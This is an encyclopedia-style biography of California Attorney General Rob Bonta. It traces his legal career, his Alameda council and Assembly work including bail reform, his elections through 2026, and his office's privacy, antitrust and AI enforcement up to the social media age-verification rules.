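# Rob Bonta: from Alameda City Council and the State Assembly to California Attorney General

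## Education, legal practice and the Alameda City Council, to 2012

Rob Bonta is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has served as Attorney General of California since 23 April 2021. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him to fill a vacancy, and voters elected him in 2022 and again in November 2026. He is the first Filipino American to hold the office. He previously served in the State Assembly, the lower house of the California Legislature, and before that on the city council of Alameda, an island city beside Oakland. In 2026 he sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

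### The office

The Attorney General is the state's chief lawyer and heads the California Department of Justice. Californians elect one every four years, on the same ballot as the governor. If the post falls vacant mid-term, the governor nominates a successor and both houses of the Legislature vote on the nominee. Nobody may serve more than two terms. The remainder of someone else's term counts toward that limit only if it is at least half a term, so Bonta's partial term doesn't count, because he took over with less than two years left. According to the *Rob Bonta* entry in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, his first full term ends on 4 January 2027, so the next will be his second and last.

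Much of the office's work against companies relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a business that breaks almost any other law in the course of its trade has usually broken this one as well. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue, but the Attorney General need not show a loss. The Attorney General can ask a civil court to stop the practice, make the company repay its customers, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total can be large because a court may count each sale or misleading advertisement as a separate violation.

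The Attorney General also supervises charities. The people a charity is meant to help can rarely sue over how its directors run it, so the state does so on the public's behalf. The office can investigate how directors use charitable assets and go to court to protect those assets. A nonprofit must notify the office before disposing of substantially all its assets.

The state constitution puts district attorneys and sheriffs under the Attorney General's supervision, an arrangement that dates to a 1934 ballot measure sponsored by Earl Warren, then the district attorney of Alameda County. In practice, these officials run their own offices and answer to local voters. The Attorney General intervenes case by case, for instance by suing a police department over a pattern of civil rights violations.

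The Attorney General is also the state's lawyer and ordinarily defends California statutes when someone challenges them in court, whether or not he would have voted for them. Bonta had spent years in a similar position as a lawyer for San Francisco.

### Family and education

Bonta was born on 22 September 1971 in Quezon City, in the Philippines, where his parents were working as Christian missionaries. They brought him to California later that year. His 1971 birth year is better supported than 1972, which some sources give. In October 1971, a newspaper in Simi Valley, California, reported his birth. Laurel Rosenhall's *Newsom Picks Rob Bonta as California’s New Attorney General* gave his age as 49 in March 2021, when a man born in September 1972 would have been 48.

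The family's first California home was a trailer at La Paz, the headquarters of the United Farm Workers near Keene, where his parents worked with the union. His mother, Cynthia Bonta, helped organize Filipino and Mexican American farmworkers. The family later moved north to Fair Oaks, a Sacramento suburb, and Rob Bonta finished first in his class at Bella Vista High School.

Bonta played soccer at Yale and earned a history degree in 1993. He spent a year at Oxford studying politics, philosophy and economics, then entered Yale Law School in 1995 and graduated in 1998. During law school he worked as a site coordinator for Leadership, Education, and Athletics in Partnership, a New Haven nonprofit, managing activities for 30 staff and about 100 children in one neighborhood. He then clerked for a year for Alvin Thompson, a federal trial judge in Connecticut. He joined the California bar in 1999.

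### Private practice and the San Francisco cases

From 1999 to 2003, Bonta was a litigation associate at the San Francisco law firm Keker and Van Nest, where his work included patent infringement, insurance, fraud and civil rights cases. The case most relevant to his later career challenged racial profiling by the California Highway Patrol. Bonta worked for the plaintiffs, on a team that worked with the American Civil Liberties Union. The case settled in 2003, and the Patrol adopted new protocols meant to prevent profiling. He was a junior lawyer among several, and the account of his role comes from his own campaign website, so it is weak evidence of how much he influenced the result.

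In 2003 Bonta became a deputy city attorney in San Francisco under Dennis Herrera, and he stayed until 2012. Deputies in that office defend the city when people sue it over the conduct of its police or jailers.

Kelly Medora, a preschool teacher, brought one such suit, accusing San Francisco police officer Christopher Damonte of excessive force. He had broken her arm while arresting her for jaywalking. Bonta, the assigned attorney, argued that Medora and her friends had endangered themselves and others by walking in the street, and that Damonte and another officer had warned them to leave it. The city settled for $235,000 in May 2008 and later fired Damonte over a separate incident.

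The jail strip-search case lasted much longer. Until January 2004, San Francisco's sheriff, Michael Hennessey, had deputies strip-search every arrestee bound for the general jail population, whatever the charge. Mary Bull, whom police had arrested at an anti-war protest in November 2002, sued in April 2003. She said that jail staff had searched her and left her naked in a cell for 14 hours, and her case grew into a class action. Bonta joined the defense on 3 September 2003, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's archive entry on the suit, *Bull v. City and County of San Francisco*.

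The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and under precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, jailers needed some reason to suspect the particular person they searched. The trial judge followed those precedents and ruled against the city on the searches of people headed for jail housing. He also refused Hennessey qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they have violated a clearly established right. In August 2008 a divided panel of three appeals judges agreed with the trial judge.

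The city asked for a rehearing in *Defendants'/Appellants' Petition for Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (Herrera, Hoeper and colleagues, 2008), a filing that lists Bonta among its four lawyers. They argued mainly that courts should defer to jail officials. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the Supreme Court had upheld body-cavity searches of detainees after visits, without individual suspicion, and had instructed judges to leave such security decisions largely to those officials. The city believed the Ninth Circuit had moved away from that ruling. Its lawyers added a factual record that the earlier cases lacked. Searches of the San Francisco jails had turned up more than 1,500 pieces of contraband in under four years, and some of the smugglers had been brought in for shoplifting or traffic violations. The lawyers could also point out that two of the three panel judges thought the policy constitutional,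 and that one of the two, Sandra Ikuta, had voted against the city only because precedent bound her.

Eleven judges heard the case again on 26 March 2009. In *Calif. defends strip searches of inmates*, Bob Egelko reported for the San Francisco Chronicle that several of them pressed the city on why it needed to strip-search people accused of minor crimes. Judge Marsha Berzon noted that these inmates had not yet appeared before a judge. Bonta replied that courts must uphold jail officials' safety decisions as long as the policy has a reasonable basis. The published opinion lists another deputy, David Newdorf, as arguing for the city. Egelko is probably right about who spoke, since he reported remarks that two named deputies made at the hearing, and the city's petition, filed five months before, does not name Newdorf.

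The city won on 9 February 2010. In *Bull v. San Francisco*, Judge Ikuta (2010) held for the majority that the policy was reasonable given the smuggling and the deference that judges owe to jailers. The ruling covered only the written policy, which was what the plaintiffs had attacked. The court therefore assumed that deputies had followed it scrupulously, and left the allegations of violence and abuse, which the city denied, for the trial court. The vote on the constitutional question was 6 to 5. A seventh judge, Susan Graber, joined the majority on immunity but agreed with the dissenters about the Constitution, according to *Ninth Circuit Upholds Jail’s Routine Strip Search / Visual Body Cavity Search Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Judge Sidney Thomas objected in dissent that jailers could now search the body cavities of someone who had broken a leash law.

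San Francisco eventually paid $450,000 to settle the case, although ABA Journal's *Divided 9th Circuit Upholds Frisco Strip Searches of All New Inmates* had reported that the decision spared the city from paying damages. The case was on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar one, *Florence v. County of Burlington*, in which the justices upheld blanket searches in April 2012. The two sides in San Francisco nevertheless concluded that *Florence* did not govern their dispute, and they settled. The court approved the agreement in June 2013, after Bonta had left. Sacramento County, which faced a comparable suit without a favorable appeals ruling, had agreed to pay $15 million in 2004.

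The two city cases are poor evidence of what Bonta believed about policing, because a deputy city attorney has to argue the client's position rather than his own. In those cases he blamed a woman with a broken arm for walking in the road and asked federal judges not to second-guess a sheriff. These arguments seem at odds with his later work. In the Assembly he was a lead author of a law requiring the state Department of Justice to review certain police shootings, and as Attorney General he opened reviews of individual killings by police. The Highway Patrol case is also poor evidence of his beliefs, since he was representing a client there too. He did, however, choose to work as a deputy city attorney, and he stayed in the job for nine years.

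### The Alameda City Council

Bonta entered politics while still working for San Francisco. He managed his friend Lena Tam's 2006 council campaign and was appointed to the Alameda Healthcare District board in November 2007. In *Questionnaire for 2010 City Council Race*, written for the Sierra Club, he also described himself as chair of the city's economic development body (Bonta, 2010). In November 2010 he won one of three open seats on the Alameda City Council. He took office on 21 December, and the council made him vice mayor the same day.

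A week later he cast the vote that defined his first months. *An Alameda Power Play?*, a long February 2011 article in the local weekly East Bay Express, traced the quarrel behind it. A developer called SunCal wanted to build on Alameda Point, the city's former naval air station. The interim city manager, Ann Marie Gallant, opposed the terms as a bad deal for the city, and 85 percent of voters rejected SunCal's plan in early 2010. Gallant and the city attorney then had a law firm investigate whether Tam, a SunCal supporter, had leaked confidential emails to the company and the firefighters' union. Tam denied it, and the district attorney declined to bring charges for lack of evidence. During the autumn campaign SunCal sent out thousands of mailers attacking Gallant, who was not running for office. Tam and Bonta won council seats, and Marie Gilmore, who had publicly denounced the mailers,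 became mayor.

On 28 December, in a closed session, Gilmore, Tam and Bonta voted to put Gallant on paid leave and not to renew her contract. The other two members voted no. City law barred a new member such as Bonta from voting to fire the city manager within ninety days of the election, and critics saw paid leave as a way around the rule. They also suspected payback for the investigation of Tam. Gilmore denied that and said the council had to act quickly because Gallant's contract ran out on 31 March and required ninety days' notice. Notice was therefore due by 31 December, but that deadline does not explain why Gallant had to leave the building at once. Tam said Gallant's presence would have made the search for a permanent manager awkward. Bonta would not give his reasons, citing the confidentiality of the session, but told East Bay Express that he had made the decision he "thought was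 best for the city."

Gilmore and Bonta then led the search for a successor. East Bay Express' *Russo Donated Heavily to Alameda Politicians* reported that John Russo, Oakland's city attorney, was a possible favorite and had given at least $1,750 to the same three politicians in the second half of 2010. Russo later got the job.

Within a year of taking his council seat, Bonta had declared for the State Assembly. By the summer of 2012, during that campaign, some residents wanted him off the council. The immediate cause was housing. Alameda had a voter-approved limit on housing density, Measure A, which its defenders justified by the island's few road connections. David Howard, who organized the recall, said that anger had boiled over on 17 July, when Bonta voted to "just ignore Measure A" and approve more than 2,400 new homes. Bonta later took the same side as Attorney General, enforcing state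 housing law against towns that resisted it.

Howard's group served Bonta with recall papers at a council meeting on 31 July. Ballotpedia's *Rob Bonta recall, Alameda, California (2012)* reproduces the backers' complaints, which went well beyond zoning. They wrote that firefighters and developers had spent heavily to get Bonta elected, and that in return he gave firefighters raises and a shorter working week, backed a sales tax that would reward his donors, and supported handing the city's golf course to developers. They also faulted him for the removal of the city manager, and complained that he had announced his run for higher office only six months into his first term and was leaving behind an unfunded pension bill worth millions.

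Bonta called the recall "a cynical effort to undermine my Assembly campaign" and said that it rested on "completely false information." He had a point about the timing, but the second claim went too far, because the vote on the city manager and the early announcement had both happened. The backers could not show from either, however, that he acted to reward donors. By October, the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator, was investigating the recall campaign on a complaint from a Bonta supporter who sat on the city's planning board.

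The organizers had 120 days from 5 September, until early January 2013, to collect the 8,374 signatures needed to force an election, but the measure never reached the ballot. East Bay Express' *Group Launches Effort to Recall Alameda Councilmember Malia Vella*, covering a later recall attempt, noted that such drives in the East Bay seldom qualify and mostly serve to embarrass the official. Bonta's election to the Assembly on 6 November made the recall moot because he would be leaving the council. He attended his last council meeting on 20 November 2012, less than two years after his first.

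## The Assembly, the appointment and two statewide elections, 2012 to 2026

### The 2012 race and the early bills

Bonta ran for the Assembly in 2012, the first year in which the top two candidates in a California legislative primary advanced to the November ballot regardless of party. In the 18th District, which covered Alameda, San Leandro and part of Oakland, both were Democrats. Bonta defeated Abel Guillén, a trustee of the local community college district, and took his seat on 3 December 2012. He was the first Filipino American elected to the Legislature in its 160-odd years, according to *Governor Newsom to Submit Assemblymember Rob Bonta’s Nomination for Attorney General*, a 2021 press release from the Office of the Governor of California. Voters re-elected him four times.

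One of his first bills, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in October 2013, required public schools to teach the role of immigrants, including Filipino Americans, in the farm labor movement. His mother had been an organizer in that movement. In 2016 he wrote a law against surprise medical bills, which patients receive when an out-of-network doctor treats them at a hospital their insurance covers. Another of his bills, in 2017, would have repealed a McCarthy-era ban on Communist Party members holding government jobs. It passed the Assembly, but Bonta withdrew it after Republicans, veterans' groups and Vietnamese Americans objected.

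Criminal justice became his main focus. After California legalized marijuana, he wrote the law that automatically cleared or reduced old convictions for minor marijuana offenses, so people did not have to petition a court. His most ambitious effort was the campaign to abolish money bail.

### Senate Bill 10 and money bail

Under money bail, a court sets a sum that an arrested person must put up to leave jail before trial. Those who can't afford it usually pay a bail company a nonrefundable fee or stay in jail. Human Rights Watch (2018) wrote to an Assembly member that in six California counties it had studied, 70 to 90 percent of people charged with misdemeanors or less serious felonies pleaded guilty and went home before their first possible trial date. Some were probably innocent, since pleading guilty was often the quickest way out of jail.

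Bonta worked on bail reform with Robert Hertzberg, a state senator from Los Angeles. They introduced identical bills, Hertzberg's SB 10 and Bonta's AB 42, and the Senate passed SB 10 by 25 votes to 11, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California's *California Senate Approves Bail Reform Legislation* reported. The ACLU was a sponsor. In August 2018, lawmakers rewrote SB 10 around risk-assessment tools. The state's chief justice, Tani Cantil-Sakauye, and law enforcement groups supported the new version, according to Courthouse News' *California Money Bail Overhaul Clears Legislative Hurdle*. It also divided the progressive groups that had sponsored the bill.

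A risk-assessment tool is a scoring method that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again if released. Its designers use past arrest records to find which facts went along with missed hearings or new arrests, and assign points to each. The Public Safety Assessment, which San Francisco already used, estimates the chance of a missed court date by adding one point if the person already had a charge pending, one for any previous conviction, and one for any missed hearing more than two years old. A single missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and more than one adds four. The total, from zero to seven, is then converted to a scale of one to six. Someone with an old conviction who skipped one hearing last year gets three points, which convert to a four. A separate calculation estimates the chance of a new arrest.

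Nothing in that arithmetic determines whether a four is "high risk." Someone has to choose the cutoff, and under SB 10 the choice mattered a great deal. The text of the law, attached to California Attorney General's *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Referendum* (2018), set out what would happen after an arrest:

- Jails would release most people arrested for misdemeanors within 12 hours, without scoring them.
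- For everyone else, a pretrial agency would run the tool and collect the person's charge, criminal record and missed court dates from the past three years.
- The agency had to release low-risk people without payment or a judge's approval, normally within 24 hours of booking.
- Local court rules would decide which medium-risk people the agency released.
- High-risk people would stay in jail at least until arraignment, their first appearance before a judge.

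The agency could not release some people even if they had a good score, including anyone arrested for a violent felony or anyone already awaiting trial on another charge, however minor.

The ACLU's three California affiliates turned against the rewritten bill because, they said, it was not certain to substantially reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial. Human Rights Watch also wanted to end money bail but opposed the replacement. It argued in a letter that the risk assessment tools rely on arrest and conviction records, which reflect racial and class bias in policing and the courts. If police stop people in one neighborhood more often than in another, its residents will have longer records and therefore higher scores, even if they behave no differently. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that whoever runs the tool can keep more people in jail by lowering the cutoff for "high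 risk." SB 10 gave the courts that control, and the group did not trust judges who had been setting bail that people could not pay. At arraignment, a judge could also order someone held until trial, with no option to pay for release.

The letter's warning that county courts could detain practically anyone accused of a crime was overstated, because the law as signed did not let local rules exclude all medium-risk people from early release. The law also required scientific evidence that a tool was accurate and minimized bias. That requirement does not fully answer the objection about arrest records, because researchers usually test a tool's accuracy against later arrests, which have the same bias. The prediction that more people would be jailed remains untested because the law never took effect.

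Brown signed SB 10 on 28 August 2018. The next day Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, filed papers for a referendum, and the bail industry paid to collect the signatures. The referendum suspended the law, due to start in October 2019, until voters could decide on it as Proposition 25 in November 2020. A yes vote would have kept the law and made California the first state to abolish money bail, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2020). Voters rejected the law by 9,358,226 votes (56.4 percent) to 7,232,380 (43.6 percent), according to the California Secretary of State's official count. In Bonta's home county, Alameda, 56.9 percent voted yes.

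Many reformers also disliked the law, so KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020) was too simple in calling the result a dismissal of their efforts. The ACLU of Northern California, a sponsor of the original bill, stayed neutral on the referendum and called SB 10 "deeply flawed." The totals do not show how many people voted no to protect money bail and how many to stop the risk scores. The state's Supreme Court limited money bail anyway in March 2021, ruling that judges may not keep people in jail solely because they cannot afford to pay.

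### Private prisons, rent and police shootings

Bonta's next major law, AB 32, brought California into conflict with the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 11 October 2019. With some exceptions, it stopped the state from signing or renewing contracts with private prison companies from 2020 and from holding inmates in their prisons from 2028. It also barred companies from running private detention centers in California, including those that held people for the federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

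GEO Group, a company that ran some of those centers, sued, and so did the federal government. By the time the Ninth Circuit ruled, Bonta was Attorney General and his office was defending a law he had written. In September 2022 a panel of eleven judges held by 8 to 3 that the ban, as applied to ICE, probably violated the constitutional rule that federal law is supreme. ICE relied on private contractors to hold detainees in California, so the ban would have let the state override the agency's decision about how to do its work. The judges sent the case back to the trial court. The ruling did not affect the ban on the state's own contracts, but it blocked the part of the law with the largest practical effect.

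The rent law, AB 1482, remains in force. Bonta had introduced a separate bill in 2019, AB 1481, to require landlords to show "just cause" before evicting a tenant. Lawmakers combined it with a rent cap proposed by David Chiu, an Assembly member from San Francisco, and Newsom signed the combined bill that October. The law limits yearly rent increases to 5 percent plus inflation, with a maximum of 10 percent. Once a tenant has lived in a home for a year, the landlord can evict them only for a reason listed in the law, such as unpaid rent or a plan to take the unit off the market. Buildings less than 15 years old are exempt, as are most single-family houses not owned by corporations. The law runs until 2030. In 2023 the Legislature tightened its eviction rules and gave the Attorney General express power to enforce them.

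In September 2020, four months after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Newsom signed AB 1506, which changed the job Bonta was about to take. Kevin McCarty, an Assembly member from Sacramento, led the effort, and Bonta was a lead author. The law requires the state Department of Justice to investigate whenever an officer shoots and kills an unarmed civilian. The department must either prosecute the officer or publish a report explaining why it will not. Previously, the local district attorney usually decided whether to charge an officer who had killed someone. Critics thought prosecutors could not impartially judge officers from departments they depended on for their cases.

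The duty began on 1 July 2021, ten weeks after Bonta became Attorney General. It does not cover shootings of people who had a deadly weapon, or deaths by other means such as restraint, so it would not have covered Floyd's death. Bonta also took up older cases that the law did not cover, including the police killings of Sean Monterrosa in Vallejo in 2020 and Oscar Grant in Oakland in 2009.

### Donations and a state grant

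In February 2020 CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, reported that Bonta had regularly asked companies with business before the Legislature to donate to his wife Mia Bonta's nonprofit. Donations that an elected official requests for a charity or public cause are called behested payments. They are legal in California, and officials must disclose them once they reach $5,000 from one source in a year. The law limits campaign contributions to legislators but not behested payments. When the recipient is a spouse's organization, the money comes closer to a personal benefit. The report raised a question about conflicts of interest, though Bonta's requests did not in themselves mean that he did anything for the donors in return.

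A similar question came up after he left the Assembly. Mia Bonta won the special election for his seat in 2021 and later chaired the subcommittee that oversaw his department's budget. In February 2023 she recused herself from matters involving that budget. She said there was no legal or ethical conflict, but that stepping aside would preserve public confidence.

In September 2024, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Bonta, while in the Assembly, had helped a company called Viridis Fuels secure a $3.4 million state grant for a biodiesel plant. About $700,000 was gone, and the company had not built the plant.

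### The appointment

In December 2020 President-elect Joe Biden chose California Attorney General Xavier Becerra to be his secretary of health and human services. The US Senate confirmed Becerra in March 2021, and he resigned his state post. Matthew Rodriquez served as acting Attorney General while Newsom picked a successor. KQED (2021) named three other Democrats whom the governor had reportedly considered: Darrell Steinberg, the mayor of Sacramento; Adam Schiff, then a member of Congress; and Rick Chavez Zbur, who led the LGBT rights group Equality California.

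Newsom announced Bonta's nomination on 24 March at the International Hotel in San Francisco, where Asian American activists had rallied in 1977 against the eviction of elderly tenants. Bonta's mother, who had helped organize that protest, attended the announcement. Attacks on Asian Americans had been rising during the pandemic, and Newsom gave this as a main reason for his choice. He said Bonta "doesn't need to be educated on these things" because of his own experience. Newsom also cited Bonta's record on criminal justice. In his press release, he listed the bail law among Bonta's achievements but wrote only that Bonta had "sought to end" the bail system.

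A reporter asked Bonta that day how he would charge serious repeat offenders, including those who had committed hate crimes. He said his values did not change with the type of crime and that California already had "enough criminalization, enough mass incarceration." The answer pleased the reform groups that backed him, but it would be harder to live up to in office. KQED noted that attorneys general usually try to stay on good terms with sheriffs, police departments and district attorneys. Becerra had angered reformers and news organizations by withholding thousands of police misconduct records that a new law had made public.

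The Legislature approved the nomination on 22 April, well within the 90-day limit. Newsom swore Bonta in the next day, according to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom Swears in Rob Bonta as Attorney General of California*. Bonta had finished 2020 with $2.4 million in political funds that he could use for his first statewide campaign.

### The 2022 election

Bonta had to face voters the following year, and he took 54.3 percent in the June 2022 primary. Nathan Hochman, a Republican and former federal prosecutor, came second with 18.2 percent. Anne Marie Schubert, the Sacramento County district attorney, ran without a party. She received only 7.8 percent, although she was a career prosecutor challenging a reformer at a time of public worry about crime.

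The Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* later that month, which helped shift the campaign toward issues that suited Bonta. The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that he promised to defend California's abortion laws and continue his work against gun violence and illegal gun ownership. But his department embarrassed him in June when it put firearms data online and accidentally exposed the names, addresses and other details of people with concealed-carry permits. Bonta called the leak unacceptable, and his office investigated.

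In November he beat Hochman by 59.1 percent to 40.9 percent, or 6,339,441 votes to 4,390,428. Bonta's share was about 4.5 points below Becerra's in 2018 but almost identical to Newsom's on the same ballot. The result therefore probably reflected party loyalty more than a judgment on Bonta's record. Hochman was elected Los Angeles County district attorney in 2024.

### Higher office, the Trump lawsuits and the 2026 election

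Bonta twice decided against seeking higher office. When Dianne Feinstein chose not to seek re-election to the US Senate in 2024, he declined to run for her seat and endorsed two candidates, Barbara Lee and Katie Porter. He also decided not to run for governor in 2026, when Newsom could not run again. Running would have meant giving up re-election as Attorney General.

In February 2025 Politico reported that he would seek a second full term instead. That December it described a "shadow campaign" that was still under way for Attorney General. The Democrats mentioned for the job included Zbur, by then an Assembly member, and Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the state labor federation. Neither entered the race, because Bonta stayed in it. Becerra, his predecessor, won the governorship in November 2026, Kuang (2026) reported for CalMatters in *It's official*.

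Donald Trump's return to the presidency had meanwhile given Bonta a national role. During the first year of Trump's second term, he filed 54 lawsuits against the administration, about one a week. The suits challenged Trump's attempt to end birthright citizenship, his tariffs and his deployment of the National Guard in Los Angeles, among other policies. Becerra had filed more than 100 suits over Trump's entire first term, so Bonta was suing about twice as often. The count is limited evidence of how much Bonta personally shaped the cases, because he "filed or joined" them, as LAist put it, and many were joint suits with other Democratic attorneys general.

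The suits became a central part of his re-election campaign. His Republican opponent, Michael Gates, had spent a decade as city attorney of Huntington Beach, a conservative coastal city that resisted state housing requirements. Bonta had already sued the city over its housing plan and a local voter identification rule. In 2025 Gates took a senior job in the civil rights division of Trump's Justice Department, then returned to the city that November. According to Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026), Gates promised to support local governments and direct more money to local police, while Bonta pledged to counter the administration's effect on California.

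Bonta led the June primary with 56.6 percent to Gates's 37.9 percent, and the Associated Press declared him the winner of the general election on election night, 3 November 2026. He has 8,584,429 votes to Gates's 4,518,548 in the count so far, or 65.5 percent to 34.5 percent. These figures are not yet final, and CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026) gives 11 December as the deadline for certifying them. Bonta's share was more than six points higher than in 2022, and he carried eight counties he had lost to Hochman, including Orange County, where Gates had built his career.

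## How technology and AI came onto the office's agenda, 2021 to 2026

When Bonta became Attorney General in April 2021, California had few laws written for AI, and his office approached AI mostly through older laws. It enforced privacy law against a retailer, antitrust law against Amazon and Google, and consumer protection law against social media companies. The office later used several of the same statutes in its AI work.

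### Sephora, the gun-owner leak and privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020, lets consumers find out what personal information a business holds on them and tell it to stop selling that information. On 24 August 2022 Bonta announced that the cosmetics retailer Sephora would pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had broken the law. KPBS (2022) reported that it was the state's first such enforcement action under the CCPA.

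According to the California Attorney General's Office, Sephora let other companies install tracking software on its website and app that showed them whether a shopper used a MacBook or a Dell, which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins she put in her cart, and her precise location. In return, Sephora could target its advertising better. The CCPA counts an exchange of data for anything valuable, not just money, as a sale, so Bonta's office argued that Sephora had to tell customers about the exchange and let them opt out. Sephora allegedly did neither. It also ignored the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends a "do not sell" signal to every website a person visits.

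Until the end of 2022, businesses had 30 days to fix a violation after the state notified them, and the office said Sephora had missed that deadline. Sephora told Courthouse News that it used cookies to recommend products and that its practices already complied. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on whether this kind of tracking is a sale. The office's reading of the law mattered more than the $1.2 million, because many online retailers allow similar tracking. Bonta sent warning notices to more than 100 other businesses.

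Two months earlier, on 27 June 2022, Bonta's own department had launched a website of firearms statistics from which visitors could download the personal details of people who had applied for concealed-carry permits. The department took the site down the next day. Bonta offered the victims credit monitoring and hired an outside law firm, Morrison Foerster, to investigate. In November the firm reported that the leak affected about 192,000 people, and that users at 507 internet addresses had downloaded the data 2,734 times in roughly 12 hours. It blamed poor training and oversight, and found no sign that anyone had leaked the data on purpose, as some gun owners suspected. The department had chosen and paid the firm, although the firm's findings were critical of it. The CCPA applies to businesses and not to state agencies, so the department did not face the penalties a company might have.

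In May 2026 Bonta filed another data breach lawsuit, this time against Chrome Holding, formerly the genetic testing company 23andMe. In 2023 an intruder had used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 accounts. A coding error in a feature for finding relatives then exposed the data of nearly 7 million customers, including 855,541 Californians, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Bonta sued under the CCPA and state laws on genetic privacy, data security, false advertising and unfair competition.

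Bonta also asked Congress not to override the CCPA. In July 2022, a House committee was about to vote on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a national privacy bill that would have pre-empted, or displaced, much of California's law. Bonta led ten attorneys general in asking Congress to set "a federal floor, not a ceiling," which would give every American minimum rights and let states add to them. The committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

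### Amazon and Google

On 14 September 2022 Bonta sued Amazon in San Francisco under the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute, and the Unfair Competition Law. He alleged that Amazon punished merchants whose products cost less on other websites, so that shoppers could not find a better price by leaving Amazon. Amazon replied that sellers set their own prices and that it had the right not to promote poor-value offers. It said a win for the state would force it to feature higher prices.

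In April 2026, Bonta obtained the release of a largely unredacted court filing, which made more striking evidence public. In one exchange, according to the California Attorney General's Office, Amazon sent the clothing company Levi's links to khaki trousers that Walmart was selling for $25.47 to $26.99. Levi's spoke to Walmart and reported the next day that Walmart was raising the price to $29.99. Amazon then matched that price. In another, Walmart raised its price for eye drops from $13.59 to $16.99 after Amazon suspended its own listing and the manufacturer intervened.

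These messages are stronger evidence than the contract terms alone because they appear to show a supplier carrying a price request from one retailer to another. But the state selected them from a large record, and the court had not yet decided what they prove. In February, Bonta had asked for an order stopping the conduct while the case continued. The judge scheduled a hearing on that request for 23 July 2026 and a trial for January 2027.

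On 24 January 2023, California and seven other states joined the US Justice Department in suing Google over online advertising under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law. Google ran the software that websites use to offer advertising space, the exchange where that space is auctioned, and tools that advertisers use to bid. The governments said it used its control of each stage to keep out competitors and take a larger cut. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for the website software and for ad exchanges, and had illegally tied its two products together. She rejected the claim about advertisers' tools. At a hearing on remedies that September, the governments asked her to make Google sell the exchange.

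Neither suit is about AI, but by the time of the Google case Bonta had already begun asking a different industry about algorithms.

### Hospital algorithms and the 2025 advisories

On 31 August 2022, a week after the Sephora settlement, Bonta wrote to the heads of 30 California hospitals about racial bias in the software they used to make decisions. He asked each for a list of its tools, both for clinical decisions and for matters such as scheduling and billing. He also asked what the tools were for, what rules and training governed their use, and who was responsible for checking that they did not harm patients of a particular race. The hospitals had until 15 October to answer.

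Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer had shown in 2019 how such harm can arise without anyone intending it. They studied a widely used program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Partly because Black patients have a harder time getting care, less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients. The program therefore gave them lower scores, although it did not use race as an input. Critics of the risk-assessment tools in SB 10, Bonta's bail law, had made a similar objection about arrest records.

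The letters were requests, not subpoenas. If the answers had revealed a problem, the office could have used a state law that bars discrimination in state-funded programs. The law's regulations cover discriminatory effects as well as intent. No lawsuit or published findings appear to have followed, so it is unclear whether the inquiry changed anything in the hospitals.

On 13 January 2025, Bonta issued two legal advisories on AI, one for businesses in general and one for health care. An advisory explains how the attorney general interprets companies' existing legal duties, without creating new ones, and makes it harder for companies to claim ignorance later. The general advisory's main point was that California law has no exemption for AI. A company that exaggerates what its AI can do may break the laws on false advertising and unfair competition, and one that uses AI to screen job applicants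 must still obey civil rights law. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to personal data that goes into an AI system.

The health advisory gave more concrete examples. Bonta warned insurers against using AI to override a doctor's judgment about a patient's treatment. He also said that a clinic might break the law by double-booking a patient's appointment because software predicted that this "type of person" would not show up. Someone who had missed appointments because they had no car could then face a longer wait at the next one. The patient would have difficulty discovering this, though a regulator who can demand the clinic's records would have a better chance.

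### Children, social media and chatbots

In October 2023 Bonta helped lead 33 states in a federal lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The states alleged that Meta designed its products to keep children using them compulsively while assuring the public that the products were safe. They sued under their own consumer protection laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law, and under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law, enforceable by states, that limits the collection of data from children under 13. Meta said it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents. Bonta sued TikTok on similar grounds in a California court in October 2024. Both cases were still pending in May 2026.

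His office has pointed to research in which young people who spend more time online have worse symptoms of depression. This association may arise partly because depressed teenagers spend more time online. The deception claims are largely about what the companies knew and what they told parents, so they depend less on whether time online causes depression.

Bonta also sponsored legislation, which in California means that he proposed or formally backed a bill that a legislator carried. The results were mixed:

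- **SB 976**, signed in September 2024, bars platforms from showing minors "addictive" feeds, meaning those that choose posts based on data about the user, unless a parent consents. It also restricts notifications at night and during school hours.
- **AB 1949** would have extended the CCPA's protections for children's data to everyone under 18. Governor Newsom vetoed it the same month, saying it would upset the structure of the privacy law.
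- **AB 56**, signed in October 2025, requires social media platforms to show young users a mental health warning from 2027.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged SB 976 as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law stand but blocked a rule on hiding the number of "likes." The law also directed Bonta to write detailed rules on how platforms must check ages and obtain a parent's consent. His department published a draft on 14 May 2026 and set a public hearing for 30 June, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

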